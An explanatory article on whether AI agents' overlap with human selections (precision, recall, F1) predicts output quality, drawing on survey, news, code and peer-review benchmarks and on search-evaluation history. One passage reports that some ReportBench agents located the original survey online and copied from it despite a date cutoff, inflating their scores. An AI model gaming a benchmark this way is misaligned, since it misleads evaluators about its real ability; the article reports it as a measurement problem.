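# Does overlap with human choices predict the quality of an AI agent's work?

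## How an agent's selections are scored against human choices

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search or editing, and decides for itself what to do next. Many agents must choose material before they produce anything. A news-writing agent searches an archive for background facts that put the day's event in context. A literature-review agent chooses which papers to cite from databases of millions. A code-repair agent chooses which files in a software project to read before editing any of them. A peer-review agent selects a few of the many possible criticisms of a manuscript.

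People have long done the same work as these agents, and their choices are recorded in published articles, reference lists, accepted code changes and referee reports. Researchers can therefore test an agent easily by taking the items that people chose for a task, called the reference, and measuring how much the agent's selection overlaps with it. They report this overlap as precision, recall and F1. They mostly want to know output quality, meaning how good the finished article, review or patch is by a standard other than overlap, such as expert ratings or passing tests. Overlap serves as a proxy for this quality, and it is valid only to the extent that the two are correlated.

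### Precision, recall and F1

$S$ is the set of items the agent selected, $H$ is the set of items in the human reference, and $S \cap H$ is the set of items in both. $|S|$ is the number of items in $S$, and likewise for the other sets.

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|S|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|H|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}} = \frac{2\,|S \cap H|}{|S| + |H|}$$

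Precision is the share of the agent's items that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference items that the agent selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is, so an agent needs both to be high to get a high F1.

Recall alone is easy to inflate. *SurveyGen* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that finds 8 of the 10 papers a human survey cites but adds more than 20 irrelevant ones. Its recall is 80%, but with 20 extra papers its precision is 8 out of 28, or 29%, and its F1 is 0.42.

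Now suppose a journalist used 6 background facts in an article, and two agents get the same assignment.

| | Facts selected | Facts matching | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Agent B | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An F1 score alone doesn't show whether an agent is cautious or indiscriminate. Agents A and B have nearly equal F1 scores, but Agent A found three of the journalist's six background facts and added two of its own, while Agent B found two and added none. An agent that selected 20 facts, including all six of the journalist's, would still score 0.46.

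The formulas also ignore the importance and quality of each fact. All six reference facts carry equal weight, whether or not the story depends on them. Agent A's two extra facts are unmatched items, meaning that the agent selected them but the reference does not contain them. They lower the agent's precision by the same amount whether they are false, dull or better than anything the journalist found. F1 is also symmetric, so swapping the two lists exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. Treating the journalist's list as the better one therefore requires a separate argument about journalists.

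The scores also depend on the length of the lists. When each item can match at most one other, precision, recall and F1 are equal if both lists contain the same number of items, and the agent's recall can't reach 1 if it is limited to fewer items than the human list contains. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) allowed their AI reviewers at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. An AI reviewer whose five criticisms all match a human review of nine has a recall of only 0.56. Whether a score is high or low also depends on how much two lists would share by chance, and on the human ceiling, which is the overlap that one competent person reaches when scored against another's choices.

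### What counts as an item and as a match

Measuring overlap requires deciding what counts as one item. In literature review, the natural unit is the cited paper. In peer review, Kim and colleagues use a single criticism of one aspect of the manuscript. Code can be divided in several ways, and the choice can change how the agents rank. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,136 software-repair tasks, gives scores by file, by block (such as a function or class) and by line. Of the four language models tested on a subset of 500 tasks, GPT-5 came first by file, with an F1 of 0.634, and last by block, with 0.375. This seems to be because it reads about 119 lines at a time, compared with 12 for Devstral 2. An agent that opens the right file gets full credit at the file level however much of it the agent reads, but reading more than it needs lowers its block-level score.

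Even when the unit stays fixed, the way a selection is summarised can change which method scores best. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, compared search methods on 345 tasks of finding the files a coding agent needs next. One text-embedding model was best at placing a first correct file high in its ranking, and a larger version of it had the best recall within the top 20 files. A third method, which uses a structural map of the code, did best when the files had to fit within 8,000 tokens, so the best method here depends on what the selection is for.

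In the news-writing benchmark NewsAgent, agents insert stored pieces of text word for word, so a selection matches a human choice only if the two are identical. Paper titles vary a little in punctuation and formatting, so Bao and colleagues count two as the same when their textual similarity exceeds 0.95. A later paper, *SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026), keeps that threshold for titles but accepts section headings when their similarity in meaning reaches 0.8, since two authors can give the same topic quite different headings.

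Criticisms can't be compared directly as text, and the overlap score depends heavily on how similar two criticisms must be to count as a match. Two reviewers may both object to Figure 2, one because the error bars are missing and the other because of its colours. They agree on which part of the paper has a problem, but not on what the problem is. Kim and colleagues calculated overlap with and without requiring agreement on the problem, and an abstract could report either result as "overlap with human reviewers". Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the human reviewers' criticisms when they only had to object to the same part of the paper, and 46.3% when the substance of the objection also had to match.

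Matching by meaning is usually done by an LLM judge, a large language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person, and its errors affect the score. The judge in Kim and colleagues' study recognised 87.1% of the truly similar pairs of criticisms and correctly rejected 96.8% of the others. Because similar pairs are rare, even these error rates can produce many false matches. If 30 pairs in 1,000 are truly similar, about the rate between two human reviewers, the judge would find 26 of them and wrongly accept 31 of the other 970, so more than half of its matches would be false. Kim and colleagues used the judge's known error rates to correct their percentages, which would otherwise have overstated the overlap.

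An automatic judge can also err by giving too little credit. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It evaluates answers by "nuggets", short statements of fact that an answer might contain. For one set of nuggets, human assessors labeled 35.6% as fully supported by the systems' answers. A language model labeled only 27.2% that way, largely because it labeled more of them as partially supported. Under a strict rule that gives no credit for partial support, the same answers score noticeably lower with the automatic judge.

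When several people have done the same task, the evaluator must also decide how to combine their choices. Suppose three reviewers each make six criticisms, and an agent makes four of the first reviewer's, one of the second's and none of the third's. Pooling the reviewers gives a recall of 5 out of 18, or 0.28. *Beyond Rating* (2026) instead proposes "Max-Recall", which counts only the best-matching reviewer and gives 0.67 in this example. The argument for it is that human reviewers conflict, so an agent should have to agree with one competent person rather than all of them.

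### Averaging over tasks

There are two common ways to compute a single F1 score across a benchmark's tasks, and they give different results. One averages the F1 scores of the individual tasks. The other averages precision and recall across tasks, then computes F1 from those averages.

An extreme case shows the difference. On one task, the agent selects a single item, which is one of the 100 in the reference. On another, it selects 100 items, including the only item in the reference. Its F1 is 0.02 on each task, so the average F1 is 0.02. But its precision and recall both average 0.505, so the F1 of those averages is 0.505. Averaging precision and recall first hides the fact that the agent selected far too few items on one task and far too many on the other.

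*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) compares the two formulas for averaging over a classifier's classes, but the algebra is the same for tasks. F1 computed from average precision and average recall is never lower than the average of the F1 scores. The two are equal only when the ratio of precision to recall is the same on every task, and the gap can approach 0.5. The choice of formula can also change which of two systems scores higher. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least report which formula they used.

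An F1 score averaged over tasks can differ substantially from one calculated from average precision and recall. *ContextBench* reports averages over tasks, and GPT-5's block-level scores are 0.645 for recall, 0.369 for precision and 0.375 for F1. Calculating F1 from that precision and recall would give 0.47. *SurveyGen* reports F1 scores that match those calculated from its reported precision and recall. F1 scores from different benchmarks may therefore not be the same quantity, even apart from differences in difficulty.

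### Three levels at which overlap might predict quality

Suppose all these choices are settled. "Overlap predicts quality" can still mean three different things, depending on the decision at hand.

At the system level, the claim is that agents with higher average overlap across many tasks produce better work on average. A newsroom choosing which agent to adopt needs this claim to hold. At the task level, the claim is that the output with more overlap is the better of two outputs for the same assignment. An editor choosing between two drafts needs this to hold, and so does anyone who wants to use overlap as a training reward, since each output gets its own score. At the item level, the claim is that a matched item is a good choice and an unmatched one is a mistake. Anyone who would cut Agent A's two extra facts from the article relies on this claim.

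Evidence for one level does not carry over to the others. *The Great Nugget Recall* compared fully automatic scoring of answers with scoring in which people edited the nuggets and checked the answers against them. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For whole systems, averaged over 36 topics, tau was 0.887, so about 94% of pairs of systems came out in the same order. Within a single topic, tau averaged 0.490, or about 75% of pairs. The study concludes that the automatic method can replace the manual one for ranking systems but is "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". Both methods measure coverage of nuggets, so these figures don't show whether coverage makes an answer good.

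*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for generating nuggets automatically, offers a plausible explanation for the drop. Annotators differ in what they find central to a topic, so any one list is a sample from a larger population of valid nuggets. Chance differences between samples strongly affect results on a single topic but average out over many. As a hypothetical example, if the true gap between two agents is 0.05 in F1, and chance differences in what the human author picked shift that gap by about 0.20 on a typical task (one standard deviation), the agent with the higher true F1 comes out ahead on a single task about 60% of the time. Over 100 independent tasks, the noise in the average gap shrinks to 0.02, and that agent comes out ahead more than 99% of the time.

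Averaging over many tasks removes random errors but not consistent ones. If an agent consistently prefers good material that human authors tend to pass over, its overlap will stay low, and a larger benchmark will only make its undeservedly low ranking look more certain. Whether overlap predicts quality at the system level therefore needs its own evidence. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), for example, the automatic judging method that agreed best with human preferences was comparatively poor at reproducing the ranking of whole systems. This can happen if a judge's few errors mostly favour the same systems, because those errors add up instead of cancelling out.

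The item level looks like the weakest of the three, at least in peer review. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 papers. The scientists judged 84.4% of the AI criticisms that matched a human one to be correct, compared with 81.8% of the unmatched ones, a difference well within chance. They rated matched criticisms as highly significant somewhat more often (63.5% against 57.6%), so a match is weak evidence that a criticism is important and almost no evidence that it is correct. Human criticisms can also be wrong. On average, 79.1% of the criticisms from each paper's lowest-rated human reviewer were correct, and an agent that repeats an incorrect one still gets full credit for the match.

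Researchers who use these scores disagree about their value and hold three main views. The first is that experts choose well, so closeness to their choices is a fair sign of quality. Bao and colleagues work on this basis when they treat human-written surveys as the gold standard. The second is that overlap measures resemblance to one set of past choices and does not show whether the work is good. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2025) defend this view for NewsAgent in *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*. The third is that the comparison should cover only core content, meaning the items most experts would include. *The Great Nugget Recall* takes a similar approach, using coverage of "vital" nuggets alone as its main score.

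## The view that overlap with experts tracks quality

The main argument for scoring agents against expert choices is that experts know things that are hard to write down as rules. For example, a good survey of deep learning cites the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks. Bao and colleagues point out that a search for papers similar to the survey's topic can miss this one because its title and abstract don't mention deep learning. A specialist includes it anyway, so an agent scored against the specialist's list gets credit for including it too, and nobody has to work out the rule that makes it essential.

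Overlap is also hard to raise with fluent prose. Bao and colleagues had six language models write surveys without a search tool. The text of all six scored 80% to 82% for similarity to the human surveys, but only 9% to 36% of their references were accurate and pointed to real papers. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest text similarity but the lowest F1 for its references, at 4.4%.

Overlap is also cheap to measure and repeatable. Once the expert's list exists, a researcher can score any number of new agents against it, and scoring the same choices again gives the same result. *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2002) argues that, for search engines, fixed test sets give researchers more control than user studies do, so they can detect differences between systems at lower cost.

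This view doesn't require experts to be infallible. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) concedes that relevance is fuzzy and varies with the person and the situation, but defends asking one person as "a close enough model of the ideal system". The best evidence for that claim comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where researchers have measured the effects of disagreement among judges.

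### From Cranfield to TREC

One of the first tests of search systems failed because of such disagreement, according to Saracevic (2008) in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*. In the early 1950s, two groups compared their library cataloguing systems on 98 requests, but each group decided for itself which documents answered each request, and their judgments differed. Cyril Cleverdon, who led the later tests at the Cranfield College of Aeronautics in England, decided that all systems should be scored against a single set of judgments.

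*Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes how the Cranfield II tests of the 1960s began with reference lists. For each of about 200 recent research papers, Cleverdon wrote to the author, asking them to state the question the paper addressed and to rate every reference in it from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Students then checked all 1,400 documents in the collection against all the questions, and asked the authors about any others that looked relevant. Benchmarks for survey-writing agents also start from reference lists, but they generally don't ask authors to rate the references or have anyone check the papers the author left out.

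As collections grew, it became impossible to judge every document. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event at which research teams run their search systems on the same documents and topics. The organisers used a shortcut called pooling, in which they merged the top 100 or so documents that each system returned for a topic. An assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, judged every document in the pool, and the organisers counted all other documents as irrelevant. Even with pooling, the main TREC task needed about 73,000 judgments a year, or 75 days of one person's work.

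### Voorhees's study of assessor disagreement

TREC had one assessor per topic, so a different assessor might have ranked the systems differently. Ellen Voorhees tested this at NIST in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Her main experiment used 48 topics from the fourth TREC. For each topic, two more assessors, from a group of 14 according to NIST, judged up to 200 documents that the original assessor had marked relevant and 200 marked irrelevant.

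Pairs of assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Scored the way agents are, one assessor's selection would have an F1 of roughly 0.59 to 0.66 against another's. Voorhees concluded that 65% precision at 65% recall is a practical upper bound for a search system, since people agree with one another no better than that.

She then built many alternative sets of judgments by picking one of the three assessors for each topic, which allows $3^{48}$ combinations. She also tried counting a document as relevant if any assessor had chosen it, or only if all had. She ranked the systems under each set by mean average precision. This measure averages the precision at the position of each relevant document in a system's results, with zero for relevant documents the system missed, first within each topic and then across topics.

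The rankings barely changed whichever assessors she used. Kendall's tau between rankings averaged 0.938, so about 97% of pairs of systems kept the same order. (A later summary of the study gives 0.890, or about 94% of pairs.) Absolute scores changed much more. Suppose a lenient assessor finds six relevant documents in one system's top ten and four in another's, and a strict assessor accepts only half of them. Their precision falls from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2, but the same system still leads. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees therefore treats absolute scores as not meaningful and allows comparisons only between systems tested on the same collection.

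An earlier experiment by Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton suggests another reason why the order held. They had two people judge which of 1,268 abstracts were relevant to each of 48 queries, and found that most disagreements were about low-ranked documents. Documents near the top tend to resemble the query closely, so they are easier to judge, and most measures of search quality give the top positions more weight. This explanation applies only partly to agents, because F1 gives equal weight to every item in the reference, including marginal ones that another expert would have left out.

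Who the assessors are also matters. Sanderson describes a study in which two groups of subject experts ranked the systems similarly, while motivated non-experts ranked them differently. This fits the view well, since it suggests that experts can replace each other with little harm but non-experts can't always replace them.

Voorhees's finding holds only at the system level, and a stable ranking is not necessarily correct. Sanderson notes that a measure that ranked systems alphabetically by name would be perfectly stable but useless.

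The evidence on whether these scores predict success for users is mixed. Smith and Kantor had 36 people use either a normal web search engine or a version that showed only results from the 300th onwards. Both groups were about equally successful at finding relevant items, because those with the worse system issued more queries. Thomas and Hawking showed people two sets of Google results side by side, and participants clearly preferred the top ten to those ranked 21 to 30. A higher score seems to mean better results, but people can often do equally good work with worse ones.

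Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment with modern search systems. They had eight retrieval researchers re-judge 43 topics from a 2019 TREC task, with two researchers on each topic. Agreement was lower than in the original study, probably in part because the topics were short queries with no description of what the searcher wanted. The systems still ranked in nearly the same order, with a tau of 0.897.

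However, systems that used large language models changed rank the most. One system, in which GPT-4o reordered the results of a keyword search, fell significantly under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors against the original judgments, as if the assessors were search systems. Their combined judgments scored 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ordering of the top ten results, while the best automatic systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. On this collection, overlap with the original assessor can no longer separate the best systems from people. A system that scored well above 0.81 might only have learned one assessor's preferences.

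### Relevant items that nobody judged

A more serious objection is that a reference is incomplete, so an agent loses credit for good items that nobody considered. This also happens in search evaluation. When Donna Harman, who headed TREC, extended the pools from the top 100 documents of each system to the top 200, assessors found 11% more relevant documents in one year's sample and 21% more in the next year's. Webis' *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023) reports that nobody had judged 22.4% of the top ten results from ANCE, a neural search system, and that its score rose from 0.652 to 0.735 once assessors judged them.

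Defenders of pooling reply that missing documents do little harm if they lower every system's score by about the same amount. Justin Zobel tested this by deleting, for each system in turn, the relevant documents that only it had contributed to the pool, and then ranking all the systems again. The ranking changed little. Voorhees concludes more generally that "bias is much worse than incompleteness", and prefers a small, fair set of judgments to a large one that might favour some systems.

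However, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, describe pooling as inherently biased against systems that did not contribute to the pool. They removed the relevant documents that only human-assisted searches had found, to simulate a much better system arriving after judging had ended. The human-assisted searches then ranked somewhat differently. Sanderson also reports one search system that found many relevant documents containing none of the words in the topic's title. Most relevant documents in the pool contained at least one, so this system would have scored poorly had it not helped to form the pool. CLEF (2020), TREC's European counterpart, presented the explanation that in a large collection, so many relevant documents contain the topic's words that a pool of fixed depth may never reach those that don't.

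Another reply is to ignore documents that nobody judged. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref that does this. It depends only on how often a system ranks judged irrelevant documents above relevant ones:

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1 - \frac{n_r}{R}\right)$$

$R$ is the number of known relevant documents for the topic. The sum runs over each relevant document $r$ that the system retrieved, and $n_r$ is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above it, counting only the first $R$ judged irrelevant documents. Suppose there are four relevant documents, and a system ranks two of them above every judged irrelevant document and the other two below one. Its bpref is $(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4 = 0.875$, no matter how many unjudged documents it returned.

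Buckley and Voorhees randomly discarded relevance judgments to see when the ranking of systems would change. With bpref, the tau correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.9 until they had discarded half the judgments in their noisiest collection, and three quarters in another. With standard measures, the ranking changed sooner. They warned, however, that a good system of a sufficiently new kind might find documents for different reasons than the systems in the pool, and that bpref might score it unfairly.

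Both replies are weaker for agents that search the open web. Pooling requires several different systems that search the same fixed collection. A published reference list is more like a pool with a single contributor, and a web agent can use sources that the list's author never saw. Bpref requires items that someone judged and rejected, but a reference list shows only what the author used. If an evaluator ignored every unmatched item, any agent with at least one match would have a precision of 1.

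Experts could instead judge each agent's unmatched items. If an agent had 20 of them on each of 100 tasks, this would take about 17 hours at TREC's rate of two judgments a minute, and deciding whether a paper belongs in a survey surely takes longer than 30 seconds. Experts would have to repeat this work for every new agent, which would lose much of the time savings that made overlap attractive.

### Agents that write surveys

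Benchmarks for survey-writing agents apply the view directly. To build *SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collected computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 that described themselves as surveys or reviews and had at least 20 citations. Four doctoral students, led by a faculty member, then screened them. Two annotators assessed each paper's citation impact, coverage, structure and choice of references, which took about ten minutes per paper. The researchers kept a survey only if both annotators called it usable, which left 205. On a sample of 250 papers, the annotators' agreement was 0.792 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An annotator can reject a poor survey in ten minutes but can hardly notice which papers are missing from a list of about 66 references.

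In SurGE, an agent receives the topic of a human-written survey and writes its own survey using a collection of 1,086,992 papers. Its comprehensiveness score is the share of the human survey's references that it cites. About 30% of these references are missing from the collection, mostly because they appeared in closed-access journals or similar venues. If the denominator includes the missing references, as SurGE's formula implies, an agent that cites only papers from the collection can't average much above 0.7.

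Su and colleagues call the human lists "the best available proxy for expert consensus on a topic's core literature" because the surveys are highly cited and peer-reviewed, though they don't claim that the lists are complete. This is a reasonable argument for using the lists when nothing better exists, but "consensus" is too strong. Citations to a survey show that other researchers found it useful as a whole, not that they would have chosen the same references, and one team's list mixes the core literature with papers that only that team would include.

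Su and colleagues tested six systems and found recalls of only 0.02 to 0.09. They mainly blame the systems' ability to select and synthesise papers, since the search tool found 68% of the human references within its top 1,000 results. But the systems received only the top 100 results, which contained 37% of the references, so 37% is the fairer comparison. Even so, the systems left out most of the expert-chosen papers they received.

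SurGE softens the penalty for unmatched papers with a separate score for citation accuracy. It uses a language model that tests whether one text supports another to check that each unmatched citation is relevant to the survey's topic and to the section and sentence where it appears. But SurGE scores a citation to any paper outside its collection as a hallucination, even if the paper is real, so an agent that searched the whole web would lose credit for good sources.

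*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the open web, using 100 surveys sampled from 678 that had passed peer review. A language model read each survey and wrote a request that the survey would ideally answer, including a cutoff date for sources. Some agents found the original survey online and used it despite the cutoff. Copying from the survey raises an agent's overlap with it, even if fluent writing may not, so *ReportBench* added an instruction not to cite it.

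| System | References per report | Precision | Recall | Cited statements that match their source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 0.385 | 0.033 | 79% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 73% |
| OpenAI o3 with search | 12.3 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 31% |

The human surveys cite 153 papers on average, so an agent that gives ten references would have a recall of about 0.07 on a typical survey even if all ten matched. Li and colleagues therefore give precision more weight than recall, whereas SurGE uses recall to measure comprehensiveness. The choice can change which agent ranks higher, because OpenAI's agent is far ahead of Gemini's on precision but slightly behind on recall. Researchers who accept that overlap tracks quality still have to decide whether to judge it by precision or recall.

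The results also show that overlap doesn't measure whether a report represents its sources accurately, which is essential to its quality. OpenAI Deep Research and o3 have almost the same recall and fairly similar precision, but 79% of OpenAI Deep Research's cited statements agree with their sources, compared with 31% of o3's.

SurGE's abstract reports "high alignment with human experts", but this refers to its two scores from LLM judges, not to recall. Doctoral researchers ranked four surveys on each topic, three by AI systems and one by people, without knowing which was which. They ranked them once for structure and once for content, and Su and colleagues compared these rankings with the LLM judges' scores. For structure, tau was 0.805 with the human survey included and 0.610 among the AI surveys alone. For content, it was 0.797 and 0.594. The human rankings did not cover whether a survey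 had found the right papers either, because the content criteria were fluency, logic, clarity, lack of repetition and lack of errors.

Across SurGE's six systems, recall and the content score are almost uncorrelated, at about −0.08, but six systems are too few to establish much. Someone who holds the view could also reply that recall is worth measuring because a judge of the prose can't see which papers are missing. Su and colleagues could test that reply by asking the same doctoral researchers to rank the surveys by how well they cover the field, then comparing that ranking with recall.

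## The view that overlap measures resemblance, not quality

A published article records one selection of facts that worked. Other selections might have worked as well, and the article doesn't show how many. Chien and colleagues consider this normal in journalism. In their account, agents and journalists often prioritize different facts, and an agent's article can be good even if it shares few facts with the journalist's. If they are right, the journalist's selection is one of many acceptable ones, and how much an agent's selection differs from it is weak evidence about the quality of the agent's work.

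A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose an archive holds $N$ background facts that would all serve a story equally well, and a journalist picks $k$ of them at random. An agent that also picks $k$ of them at random has made an equally good choice by construction. Its expected F1 against the journalist is

$$E[F_1] = \frac{k}{N}$$

With 6 picks, the expected F1 is 0.30 if there are 20 good facts and 0.75 if there are only 8. An F1 of 0.30 can therefore be normal for a competent agent when good material is plentiful and a sign of trouble when it is scarce. Scores also vary widely by chance, even among equally good selections. With 20 good facts, the agent matches at most one fact 39% of the time, for an F1 of 0.17 or less, and at least three 23% of the time, for an F1 of 0.50 or more.

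But the model also shows a limit to the argument. A second agent that fills half of its six places with irrelevant facts that no journalist would use has an expected F1 of 0.15. On a single article, the better agent gets more matches 63% of the time, ties 25% of the time and loses 12% of the time, so an editor often couldn't use F1 to identify the better of two drafts. Over a hundred articles, though, the better agent would almost certainly have the higher average F1.

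So overlap can still be useful for comparing agents even when many selections are acceptable. For it to be useless, the agent and the journalists must also favour different parts of the acceptable material. If journalists always chose from the ten most recent facts, an agent that preferred the ten older ones would score zero on every article, even though all its choices were good. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much acceptable selections vary, and on whether agents that diverge from the reference are choosing other good material or choosing badly.

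### How much one human reference differs from another

This variation is easy to measure in summaries, because several people have often summarised the same document. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored human summaries against one another in three datasets. One measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and converts its length into an F1 score from 0 to 100. The human summaries averaged only 25 to 29.

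For one dataset of 48 documents, three master's students in computational linguistics rated five human summaries of each document, mixed in with four by language models. The human summaries averaged 4.2 out of 5 for relevance and about 4.5 or higher for coherence, consistency and fluency, so texts that overlap little with one another can evidently all be good.

The choice of reference also affected which system ranked highest. Casola and colleagues picked one human summary of each document at random, ranked the summarisation systems against those references, and repeated this 100 times. With ROUGE, and with BLEU, which also measures shared word sequences, the correlations between rankings were only very weak to moderate, and some pairs were negatively correlated. These rankings look much less stable than Voorhees's rankings of search systems, which hardly changed when she swapped one assessor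 for another.

Wording probably explains part of the difference. Two summaries can report the same fact in different words, which adds little to their ROUGE score, whereas two assessors who choose the same document always match. Measures that compare meaning gave more stable rankings in the same study. The instability of ROUGE is therefore good evidence that people write differently, but weaker evidence that they disagree about what to select, which is what NewsAgent scores.

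Tightly specified tasks also seem to have fewer acceptable answers. The human summaries were most alike in the dataset whose writers had followed detailed guidelines, and Casola and colleagues suggest that the guidelines were the reason. By the same logic, a 200-word brief that must include the player's age, former club and number of appearances has fewer equally good versions than a feature.

Resemblance to human writing can still track quality when it captures something good texts have in common. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) compared 250 machine-written continuations of 50 prompts with human ones. One score measured how similarly repeated phrases build up in machine and human texts. Its rank correlation with human ratings of quality was 0.54, although the two raters agreed only moderately with each other.

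Human texts on different subjects presumably all avoid heavy repetition, so almost any of them can serve as a reference for that property. But Garcés Arias did not establish that this comparison predicts ratings better than simpler scores do, including some that use no human text. The raters may have been responding to repetition itself, which one could measure directly, without a reference. Similarly, if overlap with a journalist's choice of facts tracks quality only because it tracks relevance, an evaluator might do better to judge relevance.

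### How NewsAgent works

NewsAgent tests whether agents can write news as journalists do, by searching for missing background and adding it to a draft. It contains 6,237 articles from the BBC and the Associated Press (AP). For each article, the agent receives a writing instruction and some first-hand items from the event itself. It has to search a database for the historical items, which give background from before the event. The reference is what the journalist used in the published article.

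At each step the agent writes its reasoning and then takes one action. It can search the database, insert an item into the draft, remove an item or stop. A search uses a language model to represent texts as vectors, compares the agent's query with every entry in the database, and returns up to five items whose cosine similarity to the query exceeds 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. The agent may take at most 20 actions, including failed insertions. Under its instructions, it must build the draft only from evidence it has retrieved.

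Agents must insert stored text word for word, so a model can choose well and still fail by getting the format wrong. To separate formatting errors from poor choices, Chien and colleagues ran the agents in two modes. In one-step mode, the agent chooses an action and supplies the query or text at the same time. In two-step mode, it first chooses the type of action and then supplies the content. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout, could work only in two-step mode.

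Chien and colleagues also tested a rule-based baseline that does no planning. It runs a search, pastes the top five results into the draft and submits the draft without rephrasing anything.

| System | Mode | Search precision | Search recall | Search F1 | Editing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One-step | 0.327 | 0.292 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| GPT-4o mini | One-step | 0.282 | 0.322 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
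| Gemma 3 27B | One-step | 0.219 | 0.321 | 0.206 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4o | Two-step | 0.635 | 0.095 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| GPT-4o mini | Two-step | 0.700 | 0.094 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Two-step | 0.732 | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.152 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Two-step | 0.837 | 0.079 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-32B | Two-step | 0.844 | 0.071 | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| Rule-based baseline | | 0.040 | 0.174 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

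The search scores cover what the agent found, and the editing scores what it put into the draft. Each F1 score is an average over articles. Calculating F1 from average precision and recall instead would raise GPT-4o's one-step search score from 0.23 to 0.31. By either method, the agents' choices differ a lot from the journalists'.

### Which articles the judge preferred

Chien and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the finished articles in pairs on six dimensions, including readability, journalistic style, importance, factual consistency and objectivity. The human articles did not have the highest win rates. If overlap with the journalist measured quality, they should have done best, because the journalist's own article matches the reference perfectly.

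The most successful agents were GPT-4o in one-step mode and Qwen3-32B in two-step mode. GPT-4o had the highest F1 of all the agents for both searching and editing, so its success fits the view that overlap predicts quality. Qwen3-32B had the lowest F1 for both but higher overall win rates than GPT-4o. This is the best evidence in the study that an agent can choose differently from humans and still do well.

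The judge preferred Qwen3-32B's articles mainly for their journalistic style and importance, and GPT-4o's for their readability. The human articles were competitive on factual consistency and objectivity, where the judge often declared a tie. They were also shorter and gave less background. Chien and colleagues think Qwen3-32B's extra historical context made its narratives more coherent, which the judge rewarded.

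Chien and colleagues give the example of a BBC report that Liverpool had signed the Scotland midfielder Kirsty Maclean from Rangers. The brief BBC version gives her age, her more than 100 appearances for Rangers, her trophies and her ten Scotland caps, along with three quotations from her. Qwen3-32B's version uses the same quotations and adds context, including a mention of a club-by-club guide to transfers in Scotland's top division. They present it as a case where a different choice of evidence produces a strong article.

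The example can also be read less favorably. The BBC gives the number of caps Maclean has, but Qwen3-32B writes only "multiple caps". Some of its additions are comments rather than facts, such as the claim that the move underscores Maclean's "growing reputation as a talent capable of thriving in high-pressure environments". A reader who wanted a longer article might like the extra context, while a sports editor might cut much of it. Whether a selection is acceptable depends partly on what the article is for, and the judge was not assessing it for a particular newsroom.

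On 283 pairs of articles, the judge agreed with human evaluators 72% of the time, and the true rate is probably between 67% and 77%. This is clearly better than the 50% that guessing would give if there were no ties, but it leaves many disagreements. Random disagreements would pull the win rates towards 50%, so a true preference of 60% for one system would appear as about 54%. Such errors can hide a difference, but they don't reverse it over many articles. A consistent bias could reverse it, for instance if the judge liked longer articles for their length alone.

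### What the NewsAgent results support

Chien and colleagues conclude that similarity to human-written articles does not reliably indicate quality. Their results show that articles can overlap little with a journalist's choices and still receive favourable judgments. It's harder to show that the choices themselves were good, because a finished article contains much more than its selection of facts.

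The comparison with human articles doesn't isolate the choice of facts, because a journalist's article and an agent's also differ in length, structure and prose. The judge may have preferred GPT-4o's fluent sentences even if the journalist chose better facts. A cleaner experiment would have the same model write two articles of equal length, one from the journalist's facts and one from the agent's, and ask evaluators to compare them. If the evaluators liked both equally, that would be direct evidence that different selections of facts can be equally good.

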